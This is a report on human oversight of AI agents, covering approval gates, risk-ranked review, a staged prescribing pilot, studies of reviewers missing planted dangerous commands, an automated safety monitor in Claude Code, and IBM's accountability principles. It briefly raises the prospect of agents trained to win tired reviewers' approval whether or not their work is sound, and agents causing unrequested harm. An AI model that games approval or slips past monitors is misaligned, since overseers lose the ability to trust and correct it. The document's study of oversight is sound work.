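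Ryo, the project's lead researcher, checked for larger errors by plotting the positions of the fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposite phase, the data contain an error. The plot takes seconds to read and is far more useful than a scrolling record of everything the agent did. It can't reveal the one-frame shift, though, because the legs still alternate.

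An approval screen should likewise show the evidence most likely to look odd if the action is wrong. For a refund, this might be the delivery scan next to the customer's claim that nothing arrived, and a count of recent claims from the same address. The screen should take these facts from the shop's own records. Passi and Singh warn against relying on the reasoning a model gives for its actions, because that reasoning can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

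The evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, where scientists examined finished runs rather than approving actions while an agent waited. The cases show that experts with time to investigate can still struggle to spot an error, but they don't establish how often an approver would miss one. A shop employee approving refunds, for example, would be familiar with refunds and might find many of the agent's errors obvious.

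Even a well-equipped approver sees one action at a time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which can stop or change a single output, from systemic oversight, which looks for problems across many outputs and may lead to redesigning the system. The late claims from places with slow post, for example, need systemic oversight.

### Reviewing everything or the riskiest few

The more actions the employee has to review, the less time she has for each. In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. The shop could have someone review all 1,000 for 30 seconds each, or it could use software to rank the actions by risk and have someone review only the top 50 for five minutes each. Assume a reviewer catches 60% of the harmful actions she sees in the quick review and 90% in the slow one.

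| Method | Hours of review | Harmful actions reviewed | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 8.3 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Riskiest 50, good ranking | 4.2 | 8 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Riskiest 50, poor ranking | 4.2 | 3 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| 50 chosen at random | 4.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 9.55 |

With a good ranking, the selective review takes half as long as the quick review and lets fewer harmful actions through. It takes 35 minutes of work for each harmful action caught, compared with 83 for the quick review. But if the ranking is poor and the top 50 contain only three of the ten harmful actions, more than seven get through. The top 50 must contain at least seven for the selective review to catch more than the quick review of everything.

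Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could push either catch rate well below the assumed figure. Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. In this example, 99% of the actions are harmless, so someone who approved everything without looking would nearly always be right.

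Reviewers also reject harmless actions. If they rejected 2% of the harmless actions they saw, reviewing everything would block about 20 a day, and reviewing only the top 50 would block about one. Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can introduce errors and bias, so reviewing more actions doesn't always make customers safer.

The shop can't tell from the top 50 alone whether its ranking is good, because the harmful actions the ranking missed are among the other 950. It could spend the four hours it saved checking 50 of those at random. These checks would find a harmful action about once every ten days with a good ranking and about once every three days with the poor one. They would prevent very little harm directly, but within a few weeks they could show that the ranking needed work.

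A ranking can also get worse when people learn how it works. A fraudster who discovers that refunds above $200 go to an employee will claim $195. The random checks help with this too, since he can't know which of his claims someone will read.

### Choosing what to gate

Before ranking anything, the shop can stop requiring approval for actions that change nothing. Three of the agent's five tool calls for each refund only read information. Requiring approval only for the other two would cut the approvals for 140 requests from 700 to 280. But an agent that opens a customer's file and then emails a stranger can leak private details, so the shop should still control which files it can open.

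The most common reason to require approval is that an action can't be undone. The shop can cancel store credit, but it may never recover money sent to a bank account that the customer has since emptied. Deleting a complaint is worse than closing it because a closed complaint can be reopened. A company can sometimes make an action reversible and then drop the approval. For example, if the billing system held each payment for a day, an employee could watch the queue and cancel suspicious payments. She would then be on the loop, and this would work only if she checked the queue every day.

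The size of the possible harm also matters, and a limit on single actions measures it badly. An agent that wrongly issued 500 refunds of $150 would cost the shop $75,000 without reaching the $200 threshold, so the gate also needs a limit on the daily total. The shop should count harm to other people too. A $30 refund for a faulty heater is small, but the complaint behind it may be about a fire risk.

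Actions that affect someone's rights or access to something important should require human approval even when little money is involved. For example, the refund agent might close an account because it suspects fraud, or pass a customer's name to a debt collector. Ordinary refusals can matter too. Requiring approval only for payments protects the shop from overpaying, but it doesn't help customers whom the agent wrongly turns down, because no employee sees those refusals. The shop could also require approval for refusals above a certain value and for any refusal the customer disputes.

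These tests can conflict. A reply to a customer is irreversible once sent, but most replies do little harm, and approving every one would use much of the time needed for fraud cases. Combining the tests works better than applying each separately. For example, the shop might require approval for an irreversible action only when it could also cause serious harm. The shop should forbid some actions outright, such as changing the approval rules, because a tired employee might approve them by mistake.

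### Loosening approval in stages

A company rarely knows at launch which actions an AI system can safely take without human approval. It can start by requiring approval for every action and relax the rule as evidence builds up. Nolla Health, a digital health company, is doing this in Utah with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. The one-year pilot began on October 5, 2026.

In the first stage, which covers 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions and a physician reviews each one afterwards. In the third, physicians review only a sample. Patients therefore lose the protection of a human in the loop in stage two, even though a physician still reviews every case.

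Accounts of the review schedule differ. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the second-stage reviews are daily and the third-stage sample is weekly. According to a company post quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage, reviews take place at least weekly in the second, and a 10% sample is reviewed each month in the third. With weekly rather than daily reviews, a patient could use the wrong cream for several more days before anyone noticed.

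The company's post also sets conditions for moving to the next stage. Physicians must agree with the system at least 95% of the time, no patient may have a serious adverse event, and the state must give written approval. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks respectively, so the third can't begin before the last week of December 2026. Tying each change to results and outside permission is sensible, because otherwise a company could drop human approval just because it had become expensive.

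But a hundred patients are too few to reveal much about rare harms. If 3% of patients had a serious reaction, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, since physicians who see the system's recommendation first may go along with it. Having two physicians review each case independently guards against one careless reviewer, but both could follow the same bad suggestion. Before the pilot began, Nolla expected to pass the 95% test because, it says, clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

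Sampling in the third stage gives even weaker evidence. If the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 were wrong, a 10% sample would contain one error on average, and in about one month in three it would contain none. Physicians will also review every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a clinician. This helps with harm that patients notice, but patients may not report that a treatment isn't working.

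These weaknesses are tolerable in the pilot because other controls limit the damage. The system chooses only from approved treatment pathways, and it can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins, that clinicians take over when a treatment isn't working, and that the company sends monthly reports to the state. The same schedule would be much riskier for a system that prescribed heart medicine.

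The pilot phases out physician approval of prescriptions, but the company remains accountable. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and its partners makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. These duties apply whether or not a physician approved the prescription.

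A company that copied this approach would also need to decide when to bring approval back. A serious error, a new type of customer, or a jump in complaints would each be a reason to do so. A change of model should be another, because the physicians' agreement with the old model's prescriptions is weak evidence of how the new one will prescribe.

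## How well people catch errors when they review AI output

The earlier refund example assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions in a quick check and 90% in a slow one. Real reviewers can do much worse. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people stopped about one dangerous command in seven. But Swedish radiologists who read breast scans with AI found more cancers than pairs working without it. How well review works depends heavily on the task and on how the work reaches the reviewer.

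### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, takes two forms, which Green (2022) calls errors of commission and omission in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. An employee makes an error of commission if she approves a refund for a parcel reported missing because an AI agent recommended it, even though the delivery scan shows that the parcel arrived. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks an obvious fraud because the agent did not flag it.

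People also reject good advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

An approval rate doesn't show whether people are approving wrong outputs or rejecting correct ones. Suppose the refund agent proposes 100 refunds, three of them wrong, and the employee approves 97. She may have caught all three errors, or she may have approved all three and rejected three valid refunds. To find out, we need to know which refunds were wrong, and for some tasks nobody can say for certain which outputs are wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where the company that built a system and the company that uses it may disagree about what a fair decision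 is. So in the most informative experiments, researchers plant an error that everyone would agree is an error and count how many people stop it.

### Evidence from older systems

Green collected 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that called for human oversight of government algorithms, and compared them with research on how people use such systems. Some of the documents restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, some let officials override the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" oversight. He concluded that the vast majority of the research suggested people could not reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies called for.

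Reviewers made mistakes both when they accepted AI output and when they overrode it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms, typically to detain defendants whom the algorithms had recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training did not reliably prevent automation bias, which persisted in some studies even after researchers told people to verify the system's output. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

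Green also argued that these policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe and shifting blame from an agency's leaders to its frontline staff. He proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then win public approval. This proposal is much closer to human accountability than to having a human in the loop.

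Green's review mostly concerns systems that predict something about a person, such as the risk of another arrest. A judge has to weigh that prediction against other considerations and may not learn for years whether it was right. Checking whether a parcel arrived is simpler, so his conclusion may be too pessimistic when applied to the shop.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper reports each difference as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

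On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone. The average concealed a split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Two tasks from a single set of experiments illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI | Change from adding a person to the AI |
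|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 4 points worse |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 17 points better |

The last column matters most for an approval gate, because the alternative to a gate is usually to let the system act alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If the refund agent judges claims more accurately than the shop's employees, letting them overrule it could make the shop's decisions less accurate.

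The shop might still want the gate. Average accuracy counts every error equally, but stopping one $5,000 payment to a fraudster may be worth wrongly delaying five $20 refunds.

Those experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and mostly predate generative AI. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative systems and shows nearly the same pattern. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell 0.35 short of the better of people or AI alone, although the second figure rests on only 171 results. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

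Both analyses measure how good the final results were, not how many of the AI's errors people caught. A person could improve the average by adding good ideas while missing every error.

### Overriding a biased recommendation

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how well human overseers stop discrimination, a task lawmakers often assign to them. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to.

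About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that took both into account, strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned the last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the discriminatory AI equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

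The AI's bias still affected the professionals' decisions. Those without AI tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. People can evidently ignore much of a system's advice and still reproduce its bias, unless they specifically ignore the biased part.

An important limitation of the experiment is that participants gained nothing by being fair. They earned more if the person they chose did well at the sums or repaid more of the loan, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. The results show that putting a person in charge of the decision doesn't remove bias by itself, but professionals with instructions and incentives to look for discrimination might have caught more of it. The 13 participants in follow-up interviews tended to put their employer's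 interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The shop can't expect an employee to catch unfair refusals if it has told her only to keep losses down.

### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents provide the best data on approval in the strict sense, because they can ask a user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, long asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

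Users approve 97% of an agent's permission requests, according to August 2026 figures from Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can delete files or send data elsewhere.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that the same agent presents. They may reject a plan that contains no error because they want something different. Still, the gap suggests that people think harder about a plan, which describes what they are trying to achieve, than about yet another command in the middle of their work.

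To measure how many errors people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

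Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that it let through. Requiring their approval on top of auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

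These numbers probably understate what a careful engineer would catch, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a database was deleted. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands that auto mode blocks, and Anthropic published it to promote the feature. Even so, the commands were meant to be obvious, and the testers' lack of a stake in the code doesn't easily explain the drop over a session, since they had no stake at the start either.

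Anthropic's data from real use points the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, however, because users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so most actions in those sessions no longer wait for a person's approval. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

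### More code than people can read

Data from one software company appear to show that review can keep up with AI output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise.

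People reviewed this code less than before, so the result is weaker evidence for human approval than it would otherwise be. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. Among only the changes that people reviewed, the share with a comment fell from roughly 44% to 31%.

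Reviewers can read code carefully and approve it without comment, so the missing comments don't prove that they stopped looking. But each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and the typical reviewer still wrote comments on only about three a month. The steady rate of reversals could mean that the AI wrote sound code, that AI reviewers caught its mistakes, or that the mistakes haven't been found yet. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects, and they studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI. The study is evidence that a company can double its output without a sudden drop in quality, but it provides little evidence on whether human review prevented such a drop.

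*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, much as they had in early 2024, but by June 2026 they were writing less than half as many comments per line of code. For pull requests with signs of AI use, comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level. Counting only how many changes receive a review would miss this decline.

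### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

A tired reviewer can recover overnight, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers also face a slower and more serious problem, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument starts from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. Someone who oversees a machine needs to understand the task well enough to notice an unusual failure and take over, and people keep that understanding by doing the task. The more of the task the machine does, the less practice they get and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails.

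In their view, agents make this worse by producing plans, commands and results faster than anyone can follow. Users cope by taking shortcuts. For example, experienced developers have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assumed that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues add that users' fatigue could also make the AI itself worse, because developers often train models on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents that are better at winning that approval, whether or not their work is sound.

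The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment. The evidence that people rely too much on automation is strong, but the evidence that overseeing an agent erodes skill over time is much weaker. One study the paper cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that they would miss more errors in an agent's work. The developers' shortcuts show how people review now, but they are not evidence that people used to review better. The training loop is a plausible risk, but the paper does not demonstrate it.

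Randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues describe, provide better support. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, which are the skills a code reviewer needs. They weren't significantly faster on average. Because the participants were learning something new, the result suggests that AI can stop people from acquiring the ability to check its work, but it doesn't show that experts lose an ability they already have.

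The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment doesn't show that skills decay either. It happened within a single session, which is too fast for decay and looks more like fatigue or habit. The difference matters because breaks and fewer requests could help with fatigue, while preserving skill would take regular practice without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both. To test their central claim directly, researchers could follow the same reviewers for many months and track how many planted errors they catch.

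They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Users who switch off authorisation requests are also adapting, though not in a way that improves oversight.

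### Why breast screening went better

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a randomized trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, software scored each scan for risk, sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

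Gommers and colleagues published the full results, covering about 106,000 women, in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. In an interim analysis of 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, both groups had the same false-positive rate, 1.5%.

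The trial shows that radiologists can do better with AI than without it, on real patients and at a large scale. It doesn't show how well they correct the AI, because no group had its scans read by AI alone. The radiologists also read the scans themselves rather than approving decisions the software had already made. The software influenced where they looked and which scans got a second reader. If it wrongly scored a cancer as low risk, one radiologist would read that scan instead of two.

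Repetition alone can't explain why the testers did so badly with dangerous commands, because screening is repetitive too. Radiologists in Germany read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. But reading the scan is the radiologist's job, while a permission request interrupts a programmer working on something else. The radiologist also has the whole image and years of training in what a tumour looks like.

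The Swedish design also used people's time selectively, much as the shop could send only its riskiest refunds to an employee. The software's ranking was evidently good enough for this to work, but the trial tested the ranking and the decision support together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

In another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan that the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. The three readings together did better than the usual two. An employee could do something similar with large refunds by recording her own decision before seeing the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to keep the agent's answer from anchoring hers. It would take longer, so the shop would have to reserve it for a few cases.

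Accountability can also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. They propose that independent auditors question AI developers about work they have approved, without letting them use AI to answer, and that a failed audit pause any release that depends on that work. Nobody has yet tried this at a leading AI company. The auditors would be a forum in Bovens's sense, and they would test whether the approver understood what she approved, which a log of clicks can't show.

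Reviewers who never learn whether they were right have little chance to improve, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about this. The shop could give its employee feedback by planting errors. Each month it could slip 20 refunds it knew to be wrong into her queue, with the payments disabled, and tell her afterwards which ones she had missed. If she caught only three, the shop would know not to rely on her approval until it had cut the number of requests, improved what the screen shows her or put a hard limit on payments.

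## How IBM frames the two principles

People who want humans to stay in charge of AI often quote a page that supposedly comes from a 1979 IBM training manual. It reads, "A computer can never be held accountable, therefore a computer must never make a ..." IBM still agrees that computers can't be held accountable, but its recent guidance lets AI systems make some decisions without human approval.

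### The 1979 line

The page may well be genuine, but nobody can examine the original. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, the programmer Willison (2025) traced the photograph to a tweet from February 2017. The person who posted it said that the page came from internal IBM training in 1979, and later that a flood in 2019 had destroyed it. When someone else asked IBM's corporate archives, a staff member searched several times and found nothing. IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived, so the failed search isn't strong evidence of a hoax, but the line could have been one trainer's opinion rather than company policy. IBM's website still credits the line to "IBM Training Manual, 1979" at the top of an article by Bonderud, *AI decision-making*.

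IBM's conclusion that a computer must never make a management decision doesn't follow from its premise that a computer can never be held accountable. The argument also needs the assumption that whoever makes a decision must be the one who answers for it, and organisations routinely work otherwise. A shop's owner, for example, answers for a cashier's mistake. A computer can't explain itself to a board or lose a bonus, but the manager who gave it the job can. The premise therefore supports only the weaker principle of human accountability, that a computer must never make a decision for which no person answers. IBM's conclusion is closer to requiring a human in the loop, though only for "management decisions". Setting the shop's refund policy is a management decision, while paying a $30 refund under that policy probably isn't.

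Bonderud asks whether AI should make management decisions and answers "Maybe", adding that it will almost certainly make some. He advises businesses to keep humans in the loop, which he says could mean having staff approve an action beforehand or occasionally review the results. Only prior approval puts a human in the loop in the strict sense.

### Augmenting people

IBM's formal principle is that AI should augment human intelligence. It should help people do their work rather than replace them or operate independently. IBM's *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI* adds that designers should "include and balance" human oversight, agency and accountability over decisions across the AI lifecycle. A company could provide oversight by monitoring a system, and agency by letting employees overrule it. None of the three requires a person to approve each action, and "balance" does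 not specify how much of each is enough.

IBM has since broadened the principle. By October 2026 it described the purpose of technology in general, including quantum computing, as augmenting "human capabilities", and it listed human agency among the effects its technology should have. IBM doesn't promise human approval in either version.

IBM's guidance is less consistent about who should be accountable. *Accountability*, a guide for designers, holds everyone involved in creating an AI system accountable for considering its effects, and tells them to keep detailed records and understand where the company's responsibility ends. In another IBM article, a speaker at AI conferences describes asking large audiences who in their organisation is accountable for responsible AI. The three most common answers are "no one", "we don't use AI" and "everyone", and the speaker doubts that anyone is truly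 accountable if everyone is. The two views are compatible if each engineer answers for her own work and a named leader answers for the whole system, but a company that followed only the design guide might never name that leader.

### Two banks

*Augmenting Human Intelligence* (2023), a paper from IBM's AI ethics board, starts by saying that AI systems should support people rather than act as separate, autonomous entities. It later suggests that letting AI make some decisions alone may, "paradoxically", improve human performance, because people can spend their time where they do more good.

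The suggestion comes with a product called AI Decision Coordination. The software compares how well an AI model, the staff, and the two together make a particular kind of decision. It also accounts for the costs of each kind of mistake and of people's time, as well as automation bias and fatigue. It then produces rules that assign each type of case to the AI, a person or both.

A European bank used it on suspicious wire transfers. The bank already had AI models that had removed many of the false alerts, but its clerks still felt overwhelmed, missed a lot of fraud and were no better at detecting it than before. The analysis compared the models' performance with what the clerks did, including how much time they spent and how much fraud they found. It recommended three ways of handling alerts:

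- The AI would decide some cases without routine human intervention, because the clerks had very little chance of spotting the 0.1% of alerts that were relevant.
- For others, a clerk would call the customer to find out whether the alert was serious.
- Where the models predicted a very high likelihood of fraud, both a clerk and a specialist team could look into it.

An example helps explain the first recommendation. If one fraud alert in 1,000 is real and a bank clerk spends three minutes on each alert, she works for 50 hours to reach one real fraud. By then she may be too bored to notice it, so requiring her approval might not protect anyone.

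Still, the case doesn't fit IBM's own example of a decision AI could make alone, which is one that can't harm people. IBM says that fraud has severe consequences for a bank's customers. The paper doesn't specify whether the AI would release the payments, block them or do both, but blocking a customer's rent payment would also cause harm. The better justification is that the clerks' review added little, whatever the stakes. That claim needs evidence, and the paper gives no figures for how much fraud the bank caught before or after the change.

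In the second case, analysts at the investment banking arm of another large European bank reviewed alerts about possible money laundering. Such alert systems are designed to be cautious, and 95–99% of what they flag is irrelevant. The bank used AI to remove 30% of the irrelevant alerts, which it found did not increase its risk, and to sort the remaining alerts by risk so that analysts could deal with the most urgent first. At first the analysts checked the AI's risk assessments carefully, but after a few months they were following its recommendations "blindly", without considering the cases themselves.

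The filtering changed the analysts' job very little. If the original system raised 10,000 alerts and 9,700 were irrelevant, removing 30% of the irrelevant ones would leave 6,790, along with the 300 that matter. About 96% of the alerts the analysts review would still be irrelevant, which can make them complacent in the same way as a queue of mostly harmless refunds.

Elsewhere in the paper, IBM describes how a new employee might work with AI. The AI first tutors her, then advises her, then works with her as a peer, and finally becomes her assistant, with her correcting its mistakes. The analysts moved in the opposite direction, from checking the AI's work to following it. IBM acknowledges that this is a problem for oversight and accountability as well as performance. It doesn't report how many bad transactions got through, so the case shows that the analysts stopped checking but not how much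 harm resulted.

The first bank had measured what its clerks contributed, so its managers could explain to a regulator why people reviewed some alerts and not others. The second bank's managers would have had a harder time explaining why they relied on a review that had become a formality. Their bank would still have seemed safer to anyone who looked only at the process, because a person handled every remaining alert.

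By March 2025 IBM was recommending ways to make people think before they agree with a machine. *AI agents* (2025) suggests forcing people to take more time over a decision, or having the AI question their reasons instead of making a recommendation. The second idea would have suited the analysts, since they would have had no recommendation to follow.

### Whoever signs off

The banks' models scored alerts within a process that people had designed, whereas an AI agent works out much of the process itself. In *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI*, an undated article on IBM's website, Boinodiris and Parker ask what accountability means when people no longer write a system's "control logic", which determines what it does next. People wrote that logic in older systems made of several cooperating programs, but in an agent a language model generates it.

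IBM says that when oversight of the control logic moves from in the loop to on the loop, whoever signs off on using the agent and any automated governance systems is accountable. Automated governance is software that keeps AI systems within limits, and it can include a second AI that monitors the first.

Suppose the shop's head of customer service approves the refund agent and a fraud monitor that can freeze the agent's payments. The agent then pays a fraudster, and the monitor misses it. Under IBM's rule she must answer for both failures, and she can't excuse herself by saying that nobody approved the payment. The rule therefore provides human accountability without a human in the loop. It also gives her a reason to test the monitor before she approves it.

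A signature only covers the system as it was when it was signed off, though. If the developer replaces the model six months later, the head of customer service is answering for an agent she never assessed. Boinodiris and Parker recommend governance across the lifecycle and continuing review, which would help, but they don't say which changes should require a new signature. The shop would need to decide that, and could require one whenever the model, the payment limit or the agent's tools change.

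The person who signs may also have too little control over the AI system to be fairly held accountable for it. IBM surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April 2026. According to Rallies' *IBM Study*, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they couldn't fully control.

The rule's reach beyond the organisation that uses the agent is also unclear. Boinodiris and Parker say in the same article that accountability extends to the users, the deployer and the companies that create and adapt the model. This could be reconciled with the rule if the head of customer service answers to the shop's board for relying on the agent, while the developer answers for defects in it. But IBM's paper on agents lists assigning responsibility for an agent's actions as an open challenge, partly because the components can come from different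 vendors. The head of customer service could explain why she bought the fraud monitor but might not be able to explain why it failed.

IBM sells both agents and the software for governing them, so it benefits from the rule, which makes a customer's manager accountable when she signs off on IBM's products. That doesn't make it a bad rule, since the manager, not IBM, decides what the agent is for.

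IBM's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), the report on the survey, argues for moving away from approval because "manual oversight doesn't scale". An article on longform.social gives some of the survey's figures. Organisations reported an average of 54 incidents in the past year in which a person had to step in or correct an agent, and 17% of these were severe. Those that built governance into their AI systems reported 25% fewer incidents than those that relied mainly on manual oversight. This is weak evidence that built-in governance prevented incidents, because better-run companies may be more likely to adopt it, and companies whose staff watch agents closely may notice more problems.

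Boinodiris and Parker still list requiring human approval among emerging safety practices, along with restricting what an agent can do, monitoring it automatically, and being able to shut it down safely. They also advise companies to begin with their lowest-risk uses.

### Where IBM promises approval

Some IBM executives have made much stronger promises. In *The CHRO's guide to AI in HR*, Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources, writes that at the company "any use of AI will always include a human in the loop" and that humans make the final decisions. Her main example is pay. AI recommends a raise based on an employee's skills, the scarcity of those skills and time in the role, and the manager decides how much to give. IBM doesn't use AI to screen job candidates, because she worries that an algorithm might reject people from unusual backgrounds.

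"Any use" is hard to take literally for AskHR, the AI system that IBM's staff use for human resources. When a manager asks to transfer an employee, AskHR changes the company's records directly, according to IBM's case study *AskHR*. IBM makes nearly 90,000 such transfers a year. Whether a human is in the loop depends on where the task begins, as with the lift passenger who chooses a floor. The manager decided on the transfer, so a human is in the loop for that decision. But the case study mentions no further approval before AskHR changes the record, so if it misread the request, it could transfer the wrong person immediately. Since 2025 AskHR has also coordinated several autonomous agents on complex tasks, which leaves more room for error between the request and the result.

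In a business school talk, LaMoreaux put the policy more narrowly, saying that AI "on talent items" is never a decision-maker (CEOInterviews, *Nickle Lamoreaux on AI governance*). If "talent items" means matters such as pay and promotion, AskHR can update records without breaking the rule.

In a February 2026 interview with Sharma, *Building Responsible AI at Scale*, Vishal Chahal, a vice president at IBM's software laboratories in India, said that "critical decisions remain human-driven, with humans always in the loop". He said that agents are autonomous in how they carry out actions but don't own the business process. He also described a control that needs no human approver, which stops an agent on IBM's platform from acting on a model's output unless the output complies with set rules.

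Sharma asked him how to keep human review from becoming symbolic when there is too much to review. He answered that business decisions stay with people, and that the platform should help them by flagging bias, explaining outputs and pointing out risks. This answer is weak because the money-laundering analysts in IBM's own paper had software that pointed out risks, and they stopped looking at the cases.

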